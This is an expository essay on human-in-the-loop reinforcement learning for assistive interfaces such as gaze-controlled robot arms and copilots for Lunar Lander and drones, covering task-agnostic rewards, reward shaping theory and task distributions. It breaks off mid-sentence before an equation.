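# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for assistive interfaces: what it assumes about rewards, tasks and existing interfaces

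## How a person trains an interface, and three things the designer still supplies

An assistive interface is software that turns the signals a person can produce into actions of a robot or a computer. Someone who cannot use a joystick or a keyboard may still be able to direct their gaze, tense a muscle, or produce brain activity that an implant records. These signals are noisy, and nobody knows in advance how to translate, for example, a picture of a person's eyes into motor torques for a robot arm. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, is one way to find a translation. The person uses the interface and reports whether it did what they wanted, and the program adjusts.

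This is called human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning because a person takes part in the training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) defines it as learning from a human trainer's positive and negative feedback instead of a hard-coded score. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, uses the phrase more broadly. In his view, all reinforcement learning has a human in the loop, because somebody has to pick the states, the actions and the reward before a program can learn anything. The designer of an assistive interface has to make those choices for a user whose wishes the designer doesn't know.

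### Once round the loop

In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) had people steer a simulated robot arm with their eyes. The screen showed the view from a wheelchair with the arm mounted on it. In one task, the arm faced a row of light switches, and the user wanted to flip one of them.

At each moment $t$ there is a state $s_t$, which includes the position and orientation of the arm. The user looks somewhere, the webcam takes a picture, and software reduces the picture to a command signal $x_t$ of 128 numbers. The interface maps the state and the command signal to an action $a_t$, here seven torques, one per joint of the arm. The arm moves, which gives the next state $s_{t+1}$. The user sees where it went, perhaps looks somewhere else, and the cycle repeats. When the attempt is over, the user gives feedback by pressing a button to indicate success or failure, which sets the reward $r$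 to 1 or 0. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting position and the user tries for the same switch again.

In the study, 50 attempts took about 11 minutes, so the interface gets one yes or no for roughly every 13 seconds of use. That single bit is the only feedback on the whole sequence of torques that came before it. Researchers call a reward like this sparse. The interface is never told which switch the user wants.

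### Policies, values and the hidden task

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$.

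Most algorithms do this using value functions, which *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) defines in the standard way. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The value function $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$ is that return averaged over the actions the policy might take. In the light-switch case, the reward is zero until the end and then 1 or 0, so with no discounting $V^\pi(s)$ is the probability that an attempt now in state $s$ ends with the user pressing "success", and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is that probability given the next set of torques. A good estimate of $Q$ lets the program judge a movement made in second 2 of an attempt by a button press in second 13.

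An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, but the user has many tasks. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) addresses this with a tuple $(C, S, A, M)$, where $C$ is a set of contexts and $M$ assigns each context $c$ its own Markov decision process $M(c)$. These processes share the states $S$ and actions $A$, but their dynamics, rewards and starting states may differ. The context stays fixed for a whole episode, and the learner can't see it. In the paper's example, a website must infer a visitor's age or gender from their clicks.

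Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take this model over for interfaces, with the intended task as the hidden context $c$. The physics of the arm is the same whichever switch the user has in mind. What changes with $c$ is the reward, and also what the user does with their eyes. During an attempt, then, the commands are the only evidence about the task, and any one glance is weak evidence. So the interface conditions on the whole history:

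$$\pi(a_t \mid s_{0:t},\, x_{0:t})$$

The goal is to maximise this policy's expected return over the tasks the user actually attempts. While the user is operating the interface, nobody has to specify those tasks, because they come from what the user wants to do.

Chen and colleagues describe the same situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, which includes the hidden task in the state. The two descriptions are interchangeable for most purposes, but Hallak and colleagues point out that the partially observable version usually comes with a probability distribution over contexts, and theirs doesn't need one. They also note that the learner is certain to incur some loss in each new episode until it has identified the context. For the arm, this means that even a perfectly trained interface has to begin with movements that are partly guesses.

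### Training an interface and training a robot

Several other well-known methods learn from human feedback and are easily confused with this one. In the simplest, TAMER, a trainer watches an agent and scores its behaviour as it acts. The program fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the scores, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Because people react late, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applies each score to what the agent did 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. With 15 minutes of feedback, its agent played the Atari game Bowling better than humans did.

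TAMER treats a score as a fixed fact about a state and an action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people don't score that way. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog on a slider from −50 to 50. In the final round every dog took the same mediocre route. Workers who had earlier watched the dog behave badly gave its first step a mean score of +9.8; the mean was −18.3 among those who had already seen the mediocre route, and −10.8 among those who had seen the best one. People were grading improvement. The algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), accordingly treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour. (There is an unrelated COACH, "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans", which Celemin and Ruiz-del Solar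 proposed in 2015 and on which *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) builds.)

Preference learning asks for comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward function $\hat{r}$ under which the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

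$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum \hat{r}(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum \hat{r}(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

and trained an agent on $\hat{r}$ by ordinary reinforcement learning. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it novel behaviours such as a backflip.

In all of these, the trainer is no longer needed once training ends. The resulting policy $\pi(a|s)$ takes no command as input, which is fine for bowling or backflips because the task is the same every time. Faced with a row of light switches, such a policy would have to pick one without the user's input. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) make this distinction in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*: an agent that cannot observe what the user privately wants needs the user's input for as long as it runs, even after training.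 The user of an assistive interface therefore sends two kinds of signal: commands, which continue for as long as the interface is in use, and feedback, which matters only while the interface is still learning.

The virtual dog study by MacGlashan and colleagues is still relevant, because a user who has put up with a poor interface for half an hour may grade it generously when it improves a little. That study used a slider, so we can only guess whether ratings from a yes-or-no button would drift in the same way.

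### What older methods required

Before reinforcement learning with a user in the loop, the main way to help someone steer a robot towards an unstated goal was to infer the goal by probability. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, is the standard example of this kind of shared autonomy, in which the user's input and the machine's own decisions jointly determine the action. Start with a list of goals, for instance the objects on a table. For each goal $g$, have a model $p(x|s,g)$ of what a user who wants $g$ would do with the controls. Then, in the notation above, Bayes' rule turns the inputs so far into a belief about the goal:

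$$p(g \mid x_{0:t}) \propto p(g) \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t, g)$$

The system counted only the user's inputs as evidence of the user's goal. If it had also counted the arm's own movements, the arm would have drifted towards the goal already estimated as most likely, and that drift would have raised the estimate further.

"Hindsight" refers to how the robot acts when it is unsure of the user's goal. It scores each action as though the uncertainty would vanish at the next step, which means averaging the action's value over all the goals, weighted by their probability. If moving forward helps with both the cup and the canteen, the arm moves forward without waiting to find out which one the user wants. In a longer version of the work, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) explain that a system that waits for a confident prediction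 before helping may not get one until the user has almost reached the goal. The method made users of a robot arm faster, with less input, but they still tended to prefer a simpler system that predicts the goal first, because it left them more in control.

To run the calculation, the designer needs the robot's dynamics, a complete list of goals, and a user model, which usually comes from recorded demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues object to each. An accurate model of the dynamics can be harder to learn than the task itself. A fixed list excludes goals that are easy to judge but hard to specify. And people make systematic mistakes, so a program that infers their goals by assuming they act sensibly will get some of them wrong. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell's set-up had a fourth requirement, a known function from joystick movements to arm movements. That function is a working direct-control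 interface, which a person who can only provide gaze input doesn't have.

Supervised calibration requires labels rather than goals and dynamics. The designer collects pairs of commands and correct actions, fits a model to them, and leaves it fixed. In *X2T*, a paper about typing with one's eyes, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways of getting the labels. The user can state the correct action, which they may be unable to do, or the designer can set a calibration task whose best action is already known and assume the user is trying to take it. Those tasks may look nothing like what the user later wants to do, and lighting and head position change in the meantime, so someone has to keep interrupting the user to recalibrate.

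Chen and colleagues had another difficulty when they built a calibrated interface to compare with their own. To get labelled pairs, they recorded the eye movements of people watching videos of the arm flipping switches by itself. This only works if people's eyes move the same way when watching a robot as when steering one, and Chen and colleagues warn that they often don't.

### The 2023 claim

In their 2023 paper Gao and colleagues give a short account of what happened next. Earlier work on learned interfaces, they write, needed some combination of a user model, a list of candidate tasks and correct labels for the commands. Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning did away with these, but it still assumed a task-agnostic reward function, a task distribution or a prior interface. They cite three papers for this, jointly, without saying which paper relies on which assumption. The papers themselves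 settle the main attributions:

| Work | Main assumption | What the designer supplies | What the user supplies as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Task-agnostic reward | Score terms that hold whatever the user intends, such as a penalty for collisions | A success or failure signal, typically once per attempt |
| Chen and colleagues | Task distribution | A supply of practice tasks, with a description and a reward function for each | A button press for success or failure |
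| Gao and colleagues, *X2T* | Prior interface | A default interface that already types, and recordings of its use | Backspaces, which mark wrong selections |

Reddy, Dragan and Levine co-wrote all three papers and the 2023 paper, so this is one research group describing its own earlier work (*X2T* first appeared at a conference in 2021). The group knows those three papers well, but its description is rather narrow as a survey of the field and can only cover the literature up to 2023.

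The table also simplifies what the papers describe. Reddy and colleagues' system picks the good action closest to the one the user suggests, so the user must already have a way of suggesting actions, which amounts to a prior interface. Chen and colleagues' method requires a reward function for every practice task. In their user study, they also started the learning interface from the calibrated one, including its video recordings.

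The last column matters as much as the second. All three systems need the user's judgement, and they must receive it even when the interface works badly. *X2T* explicitly assumes that the user can backspace without going through the interface, for example by pressing a button. Pressing even one button reliably can be hard for a person with very little movement.

### Why something has to be assumed

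Participants in Chen and colleagues' study steered with their eyes in different ways. Some looked straight at the target. Others looked at distant parts of the screen to indicate different targets, exaggerated their gaze to correct the arm, or guided it through intermediate positions one at a time. A glance to the far left might mean "the left switch", "you have gone too far right", or something only that user would understand.

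A toy case with invented numbers shows how bad this is. There are two switches, and the user is equally likely to want either. Ann looks towards the switch she wants nine times out of ten. Bob has the opposite habit and looks away from it nine times out of ten. When Ann looks left, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that she wants the left switch; when Bob looks left, it gives 0.1. Yet both of them look left exactly half the time, so recordings of their eyes alone could never tell an interface which of them it is dealing with. If the designer assumes an Ann and gets a Bob, the interface will go for the wrong switch nine times out of ten, with a calculated confidence of 90% on every attempt. (Formal work on inferring preferences from behaviour has a general version of this problem.)

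Feedback helps the interface tell Ann from Bob. Suppose the user looks left, the arm flips the left switch, and the user presses "success". If Ann and Bob were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now nine to one that the user is Ann. If there were only two possible habits, a few attempts would be enough to identify the user's, and the designer would need no further assumption. But real command signals have 128 numbers at every moment and the arm has seven joints, so the number of possible habits is enormous, and the interface has to learn to move the arm at the same time. When Chen and colleagues trained a standard algorithm from scratch in simulation, using only success signals, its success rate was zero.

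The three assumptions mostly save the user time or, as Gao and colleagues put it in 2023, make better use of scarce data from the user. A prior interface provides a first guess about the user's habits, based on the assumption that the user is more or less like Ann. A task distribution lets the robot practise flipping switches before the user arrives, so the user's feedback only has to show which behaviour goes with which command. A task-agnostic reward saves the user from having to teach the robot, one failed attempt at a time, that crashing is bad, but it doesn't help the robot tell whether the user is like Ann or Bob.

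## Task-agnostic rewards: what can be scored without knowing the user's goal

Reddy and colleagues wrote their reward as the sum of a task-agnostic part and a part that comes from the user:

$$R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{general}}(s,a,s') + R_{\text{feedback}}(s,a,s')$$

The designer writes $R_{\text{general}}$, so a program can calculate it at every step, even in a simulation with no user present. $R_{\text{feedback}}$ is the user's success or failure signal, which has no known formula and is available only once the user gives it. $R_{\text{general}}$ requires no effort from the user, but it is hard to find terms for it that hold for every user.

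### The user's input as one more observation

Most of the experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags using side thrusters and a main engine. The program receives the craft's position, velocity and angle, but only the player can see the flags. Reddy and colleagues call the player the pilot and the learned policy the copilot.

The copilot's observation is the state with the pilot's key press $a^h$ attached, $\tilde{s} = (s, a^h)$. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the action value $Q(\tilde{s},a)$. After each recorded step, the estimate moves towards

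$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}_{t+1}, a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This is how the pilot's intention gets into the program without any variable for the flags. On flights where the pilot pressed "left" and the craft went left, the success reward arrived more often, so going left comes to have a higher value when the pilot is pressing "left".

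The program updates its estimates only between flights, because updating at every step can make the game lag for the user. It also reacts only to the current key press. Reddy and colleagues found that this version worked better on their tasks than one with memory, although earlier presses also carry information about the goal in principle.

Doing without a list of goals can reduce performance. In simulation, when the designers supplied the possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of the pilot, a copilot that inferred the site outperformed the one that read raw key presses. Reddy and colleagues recommend using such knowledge wherever it exists.

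### Overruling the user: the alpha rule

People steer by watching what their last command did. If the copilot always takes the action with the highest $Q$ value, the user's commands may repeatedly have no effect. The user's input then gets worse, and that input is the copilot's only evidence about the goal.

Reddy and colleagues' copilot instead executes the action most similar to the pilot's suggestion, out of those that are good enough. To decide what is good enough, it subtracts the value of the worst action from all of them, $Q'(\tilde{s},a) = Q(\tilde{s},a) - \min_{a'} Q(\tilde{s},a')$. An action qualifies if

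$$Q'(\tilde{s},a) \geq (1-\alpha)\,Q'(\tilde{s},a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the tolerance for poor suggestions. The subtraction is there because values can be negative. If the best action were worth −10, half of that would be −5, and not even the best action would reach the threshold.

In an example with invented values, the pilot suggests "left thruster, main engine off", which is worth 2. "Left thruster, main engine on" is worth 7, and "right thruster, main engine on" is worth 10. After the subtraction, the values are 0, 5 and 8. Similarity in the Lander experiments is the number of controls on which two actions agree, so the action worth 7 is closer to the suggestion than the action worth 10.

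| $\alpha$ | Threshold | Original values that qualify | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | Right, engine on (10) |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 10 | Right, engine on (10) |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 10 and 7 | Left, engine on (7) |
| 1 | 0 | 10, 7 and 2 | Left, engine off (2), as suggested |

At 0.6, the copilot steers in the direction the pilot requested but adds an unrequested engine burn. At 0, it uses the pilot's suggestion only as information, and at 1, it never interferes.

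Under this rule, the worst action has a shifted value of 0, so it qualifies only when $\alpha$ is 1 or all the actions are equally good. If the actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, a pilot who suggests the last one is overruled at every lower $\alpha$, although the choice hardly matters. Because the rule depends only on proportions, it is insensitive to the units of the reward, but it also doesn't distinguish a trivial mistake from a fatal one.

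### Simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The laggy pilot followed a working landing policy but repeated its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step. The noisy pilot also followed a working landing policy but acted at random 30% of the time. The sensor pilot only fired the side thruster towards the landing site and never used the main engine.

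| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot | Training flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.026 | – | 0.156 | 742 |
| Sensor | 0.000 | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 800 |
| Laggy | 0.150 | 0.287 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 236 |
| Noisy | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.700 | 0.160 | 604 |

The copilot prevented far more crashes than it produced landings. The share of flights that ended in neither a success nor a crash rose from 10% when the laggy pilot flew alone to about 53% with the copilot. Without any handicap, the pilot succeeded 72% of the time. The copilot's results are roughly what one would expect if it learned mostly from the general part of the reward, though the experiment doesn't separate the two parts.

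The last column shows how much flying this would require of a real person. A flight lasts up to 20 seconds, so 236 flights could take over an hour and 800 could take more than four hours.

A copilot trained without a pilot helped the laggy pilot about as much as one trained with it (success rates of 29% and 31% over 100 flights). It didn't help the sensor pilot, who succeeded only 2% of the time with it. A copilot that learns to fly without a user can't learn that someone is using the thrusters as a pointer, and people who need assistive interfaces may well have to signal in a similar way.

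### Human pilots

In the main user study, 12 people each flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot, after 20 practice flights. The study was partly meant to test whether people would cope with an interface that sometimes overrules them. Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions so that improvement with practice would not favour either one.

All 12 participants succeeded more and crashed less with the copilot. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the copilot's effect with how much that effect varied between people, showed very large effects on both successes ($F(1,11) = 165.0$) and crashes ($F(1,11) = 260.0$), with $p < 0.0001$ for each.

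These results, however, come from a game that Reddy and colleagues had made easier for human players by making the craft's legs more resistant to impact. The copilot had trained without a pilot and then adapted to each person's data. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.6 by judgement, and to 0 whenever the person wasn't pressing a key. A player who wanted the craft to do nothing had to press an extra key for that.

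That last adjustment makes sense for a student at a keyboard, but it would be more awkward for someone who tires quickly, because the copilot would take control whenever they rested.

The second study used a real quadrotor drone. Four participants had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair, while seeing only the camera's video. The copilot received the pad's location but not the participant's target object. It had trained in a simulation that treated the drone as a point and left out wind and sensor noise. Participants rarely reached the pad alone but consistently reached it with the copilot ($F(1,3) = 44.1$ for successes and $62.3$ for crashes, $p < 0.01$ for both). Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants.

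The quadrotor study also provides little evidence about the alpha rule. Alpha was 1 when the person pressed a key and 0 when they didn't, so the rule simply switched control between the person and the copilot. Participants used it that way, turning the drone towards the object and then letting the copilot fly to the pad. The experimenter, rather than the user, also pressed the button that signalled success.

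In both studies, the human and copilot together crashed significantly more often than the copilot alone, but also succeeded significantly more often. Both differences held for each participant separately ($p < 0.01$). Without a pilot, the copilot crashes on about 16% of flights and lands in the right place on fewer than 3% (the "None" row of the table above). It can be fairly safe because it isn't steering toward any particular place. A designer who compared these systems on crash rate alone would therefore choose the copilot that takes no input from the user.

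### How task-agnostic were the rewards?

Reddy and colleagues' standard example of a general reward is a penalty for collisions, but in their experiments they put the crash penalty in the feedback part and other terms in the general part.

For Lunar Lander it penalised speed and tilt, on the grounds that moving fast and tipping over are dangerous for any pilot. These penalties would hinder a pilot who wants to drop quickly and brake at the last moment, or one who tilts the craft to move sideways to a distant site with the main engine. Participants found the copilot useful for avoiding crashes but too aggressive in stabilising the craft, which slowed the descent.

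For the quadrotor, the general part of the reward penalised distance from the landing pad. Reddy and colleagues justify this by saying that approaching the pad is useful whatever the pilot wants the camera to see. That is true in their experiment, where every user had to land on the pad, but it means the designer has already built half of the task into the reward. The penalty would work against anyone who wanted to land on a table, or hover by a window to see who was at the door. Reddy and colleagues' blog post about the method opens with the example of a pilot tracking a herd of animals. Under this reward, that pilot would be penalised more as they followed the herd further from the pad.

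A reward is task-agnostic only relative to some set of tasks. The Lander penalty covers a fairly broad set, while the quadrotor penalty covers landings on one pad. According to the blog post, rich general rewards are hard to design. I expect this to get harder as the reward gets more helpful, because giving more guidance on what to do requires building in more information about what the user wants.

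### When an added reward leaves the best policy alone

There is an exact condition for this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide a learner towards behaviour the designer wants. They proved that a shaping reward $F$ never changes which policies are best if it has the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

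where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The learner gains reward for moving to a state with higher potential and loses it again on the way back.

The intermediate potentials cancel along any path. Without discounting, going from $s_0$ to $s_1$ to $s_2$ adds rewards of $\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and $\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$, which sum to $\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$. If every episode finishes in an end state with potential 0, the added rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the learner does. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the equivalent result for action values, in which each $Q(s,a)$ becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The same amount is subtracted for every action available in a state, so the ranking of those actions doesn't change.

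In Klassen's example of reward shaping gone wrong, a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If it also gets a 3-point bonus for each step in the right direction, a step forward followed by a step back earns a net 1 point. With unlimited time, riding in circles then earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. With a potential-based bonus, the step back loses 3 extra points, so circling no longer earns points.

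An ordinary penalty usually lacks this form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct rewards, which score the state itself, from potential-based rewards, which score improvement. Take the person who wants to hover by the window, 5 metres from the pad, for 20 seconds. Suppose this is worth 50 points to them and the penalty is 1 point per second for each metre from the pad. The penalty for hovering is then 100 points, so the best policy under the combined reward is to skip the window. If the potential is minus the distance to the pad, flying out loses 5 points, hovering loses none, and flying back regains the 5 (ignoring discounting), so the window is still worth visiting.

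Reddy and colleagues give no formula for their speed, tilt and distance penalties, so whether these change the best policy depends on how one reads them. Penalizing the current speed at every step can change the best policy, while rewarding a drop in speed since the previous step can be potential-based, which would leave the best policy unchanged.

This also matters for the alpha rule, which uses only differences between action values in the same state. A potential leaves those differences unchanged, so with accurate values the copilot would overrule the pilot on exactly the same occasions. But a penalty can change the differences. In the earlier example, suppose a tilt penalty lowers the middle action's value from 7 to 4. Its shifted value falls from 5 to 2, below the threshold of 3.2 at $\alpha = 0.6$, so a pilot who suggests going left now goes right.

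Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward of another form may make the learner's policy worse unless the designer knows more about the decision process. Rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is harmless too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. Sometimes the designer does know more, for example that a user's best policy never triggers a certain penalty. Adding that penalty keeps the policy optimal, because its return stays the same and the returns of other policies can only fall. A crash penalty is therefore much safer than a speed penalty, since most users' plans involve moving but not crashing.

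Even a crash penalty isn't perfectly neutral across users' goals when outcomes are uncertain. A user reaching for a phone in an emergency might accept a 5% chance of knocking over a glass, and a large enough penalty would make the arm too slow or cautious for them.

According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the optimal value function itself, which makes learning easy. But for an assistive interface, that function depends on the user's hidden task. A potential based on the landing pad would speed up learning for users who want to land there and could slow it down for everyone else. Under the theorem, the interface would still learn the right policy for those other users eventually, but a user with patience for only 50 attempts may give up before then.

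### Changing the user's action as little as possible

In Reddy and colleagues' method, the user still has to judge each attempt during training. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) drops that requirement. Its copilot never receives a reward for the user's goal and treats the general reward as a constraint to satisfy rather than a score to maximise.

The user issues an action $a_h$, the copilot adds a correction $a_r$, called the residual, and the machine executes $a_h + a_r$. The copilot's policy $\pi_r$ solves

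$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,\|a_r\|\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_r) > d$$

where $J$ is the expected return from the general reward and $d$ is a floor that the designer sets. Minimising the correction rules out the trivial way to avoid collisions, which is to cancel every command and stay put. During training, a multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of falling below the floor. It rises while the return is too low, which pushes the copilot to intervene more, and it falls once the return is high enough.

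Schaff and Walter tested this on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls and on a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a floating target. The general reward penalised crashing and flying out of bounds, with extra terms that encouraged low speed and level flight. The constraint set a minimum for the total of all these terms, so it again included a preference for going slowly.

The main result supports task-agnostic rewards. Sixteen people flew the lander with the copilot and with a placebo that did nothing, without knowing which was which. They also used the same copilot to fly to a random point on the screen, and it had no information about which task they were doing. With the copilot, every participant succeeded significantly more often on both tasks (the largest $p$-values were about 0.00001 for landing and 0.004 for reaching), and average success at landing was 90%. Reddy and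 colleagues' participants had managed between 30% and 80%, but Schaff and Walter warn against a strict comparison because the controls and the craft's legs were different.

The quadrotor results were weaker. Of another 16 people, 11 crashed significantly less with the copilot, but only 7 reached the target significantly more often. Participants commonly said that the copilot stabilised the drone by overriding their commands, and they ran out of time more often as a result.

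The same conflict is more extreme with simulated pilots. A laggy pilot flying the quadrotor alone reached the target 67.6% of the time and crashed 23.4% of the time. With a copilot trained on that kind of pilot, crashes fell to 0.8%, but success also fell, to 6.0%. The reported reward still improved from −24 to −0.3, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have concluded that the copilot worked very well.

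The formula allows this because the copilot minimises interference only among policies that meet the constraint. When the user's command conflicts with the constraint, the constraint takes priority, and the formula doesn't limit the size of the correction. If the constraint includes low speed and the user's goal requires high speed, the copilot overrides the user.

Removing the user's feedback also meant that training again required a model of the user. Training took 100 million time steps, far too many for a person, so Schaff and Walter recorded 9 people flying the lander and 14 flying the drone, and trained networks to imitate them. The results depended heavily on which simulated pilot the copilot trained with. On the drone, a copilot trained with a noisy pilot left the laggy pilot's success rate almost unchanged, at 70.0%, instead of sharply lowering it.

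Like Reddy and colleagues' method, this one needs a prior interface, because the copilot can only add a correction to an existing motor command.

### Constraints and corrections since 2025

Newer work has kept the idea of minimal correction and tried to narrow what the general score measures. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a safety filter for a realistic car-racing simulator. The designer defines only what counts as failure, such as leaving the track or touching another car, through a margin $g(x)$ that is negative in failed states. The filter then learns a safety value

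$$V(x) = \min\{\,g(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\,\}$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows when the driver takes action $u$ in state $x$. This is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it drives as safely as possible from now on. Because it takes a minimum and doesn't add up rewards, a driver builds up no debt by going fast. Speed matters only if it leaves no safe way out.

A conventional filter of this kind waits until $V$ reaches zero and then takes over completely, which drivers find abrupt. Oh and colleagues' filter chooses the action closest to the driver's own that keeps the safety value from shrinking too quickly, so it steps in earlier and more gently. In a study with 83 people, it improved safety and satisfaction over unassisted driving without reducing the drivers' sense of control. It also did better than a conventional filter on control, comfort and satisfaction. However,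 its definition of failure is still specific to racing, so the filter would resist a driver who wanted to pull off the track.

On real robot arms, rewards meant to be general tend to include task knowledge again. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a residual copilot for fitting gears, pegs and nuts. Like Reddy and colleagues, they split the reward into "goal-agnostic" terms and a success signal for the specific task. The goal-agnostic terms include penalties for excessive force and for dropping the part, which few users would object to. They also include a penalty for tilting the gripper, which would hinder a user pouring a drink, and a bonus for holding the part directly above its target position. To calculate that bonus, the designer has to know where the part is supposed to go.

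In a study with 16 people, Sha and colleagues' copilot raised success rates, by up to 30% for threading nuts. They also tested a copilot that used the same reward but trained with a different simulated user, a network that imitated recordings of people. When they paired this copilot with an expert simulated pilot, average progress fell from 0.99 to 0.44 on the peg task and from 0.61 to zero on the nut task. They suggest that it had learned behaviour that earned only the general rewards, because it rarely received the success signal in training.

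*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) removes the goal from the copilot's observations instead of from the reward. An expert policy learns the task with full information, and the copilot learns from recordings of the expert's flights with the goal deleted. A separate function then selects either the pilot's action or the copilot's at each moment. The designer doesn't have to invent a general penalty, but what the copilot learns as sensible behaviour depends on the goals the expert practised.

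*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) counts training on goal-agnostic constraints among current methods, which it describes as effective at correcting individual movements. It adds that these methods don't infer the user's intended task or plan a sequence of steps towards it, and that they may struggle with behaviour absent from training.

Users do not always want the amount of correction that would most improve their scores. *SAPS* (2026) cites a study by Gopinath and colleagues with 17 participants, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some users preferred to keep control even when giving it up would have improved their performance. Reddy and colleagues' system can accommodate this preference through $\alpha$, but in their human studies the experimenters chose its value.

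## Task distributions: practising in advance the tasks a user might want

The quadrotor copilot helped its pilots because its designers had correctly assumed that everyone would want to land on the pad. Chen and colleagues' ASHA (short for "assistive teleoperation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning") makes a broader assumption. The designer specifies a range of tasks that a user might want, and the robot practises them before the user arrives.

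### Practice without a user

The designer supplies a task distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$. Each task drawn from it has its own reward function and a specification $\tau$, a short numerical description of the task. For a light switch, the specification is the switch's position in space. The reward is negative until the arm flips the right switch, increasing as the hand gets closer, and 0 after that. For a bottle behind a sliding door, the robot gets half a point for opening the door and half for reaching the bottle. These reward functions give far more guidance than a user could with a yes-or-no button.

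Chen and colleagues split the robot's policy into two networks. A specification encoder $f^{\text{spec}}$ compresses the description into a code $z$ of three numbers, and a second network $g$ turns the state and the code into torques:

$$\pi^{\text{spec}}(a_t \mid s_t; \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim f^{\text{spec}}(z \mid \tau)}\,[\,g(a_t \mid s_t, z)\,]$$

Each value of $z$ stands for a skill, such as flipping the second switch. During training, a penalty called a variational information bottleneck pulls the distribution of $z$ towards a standard normal, which pushes the encoder to keep only the details the arm needs. Extra detail in $z$ would make the next phase harder, because the interface would have to infer it from the user's gaze.

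Practice took a million simulated steps for the switches and 3.15 million for the bottles, where the robot also started from 5,000 demonstrations by a scripted program. At the pace of the user study, that is about 18 and 57 hours of arm movement. The practice takes none of the user's time, but it requires a simulator that resembles the user's home. The user study also took place in simulation, so it didn't test whether the skills would carry over to a real arm.

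### Turning one button press into many labels

In the second phase $g$ stays fixed. A new network, the input encoder $f^{\text{inpt}}$, maps the user's gaze and the state of the arm to a code $z$, and $g$ turns the code into torques as before. Together they form the interface $\pi^{\text{inpt}}$. It learns by minimising

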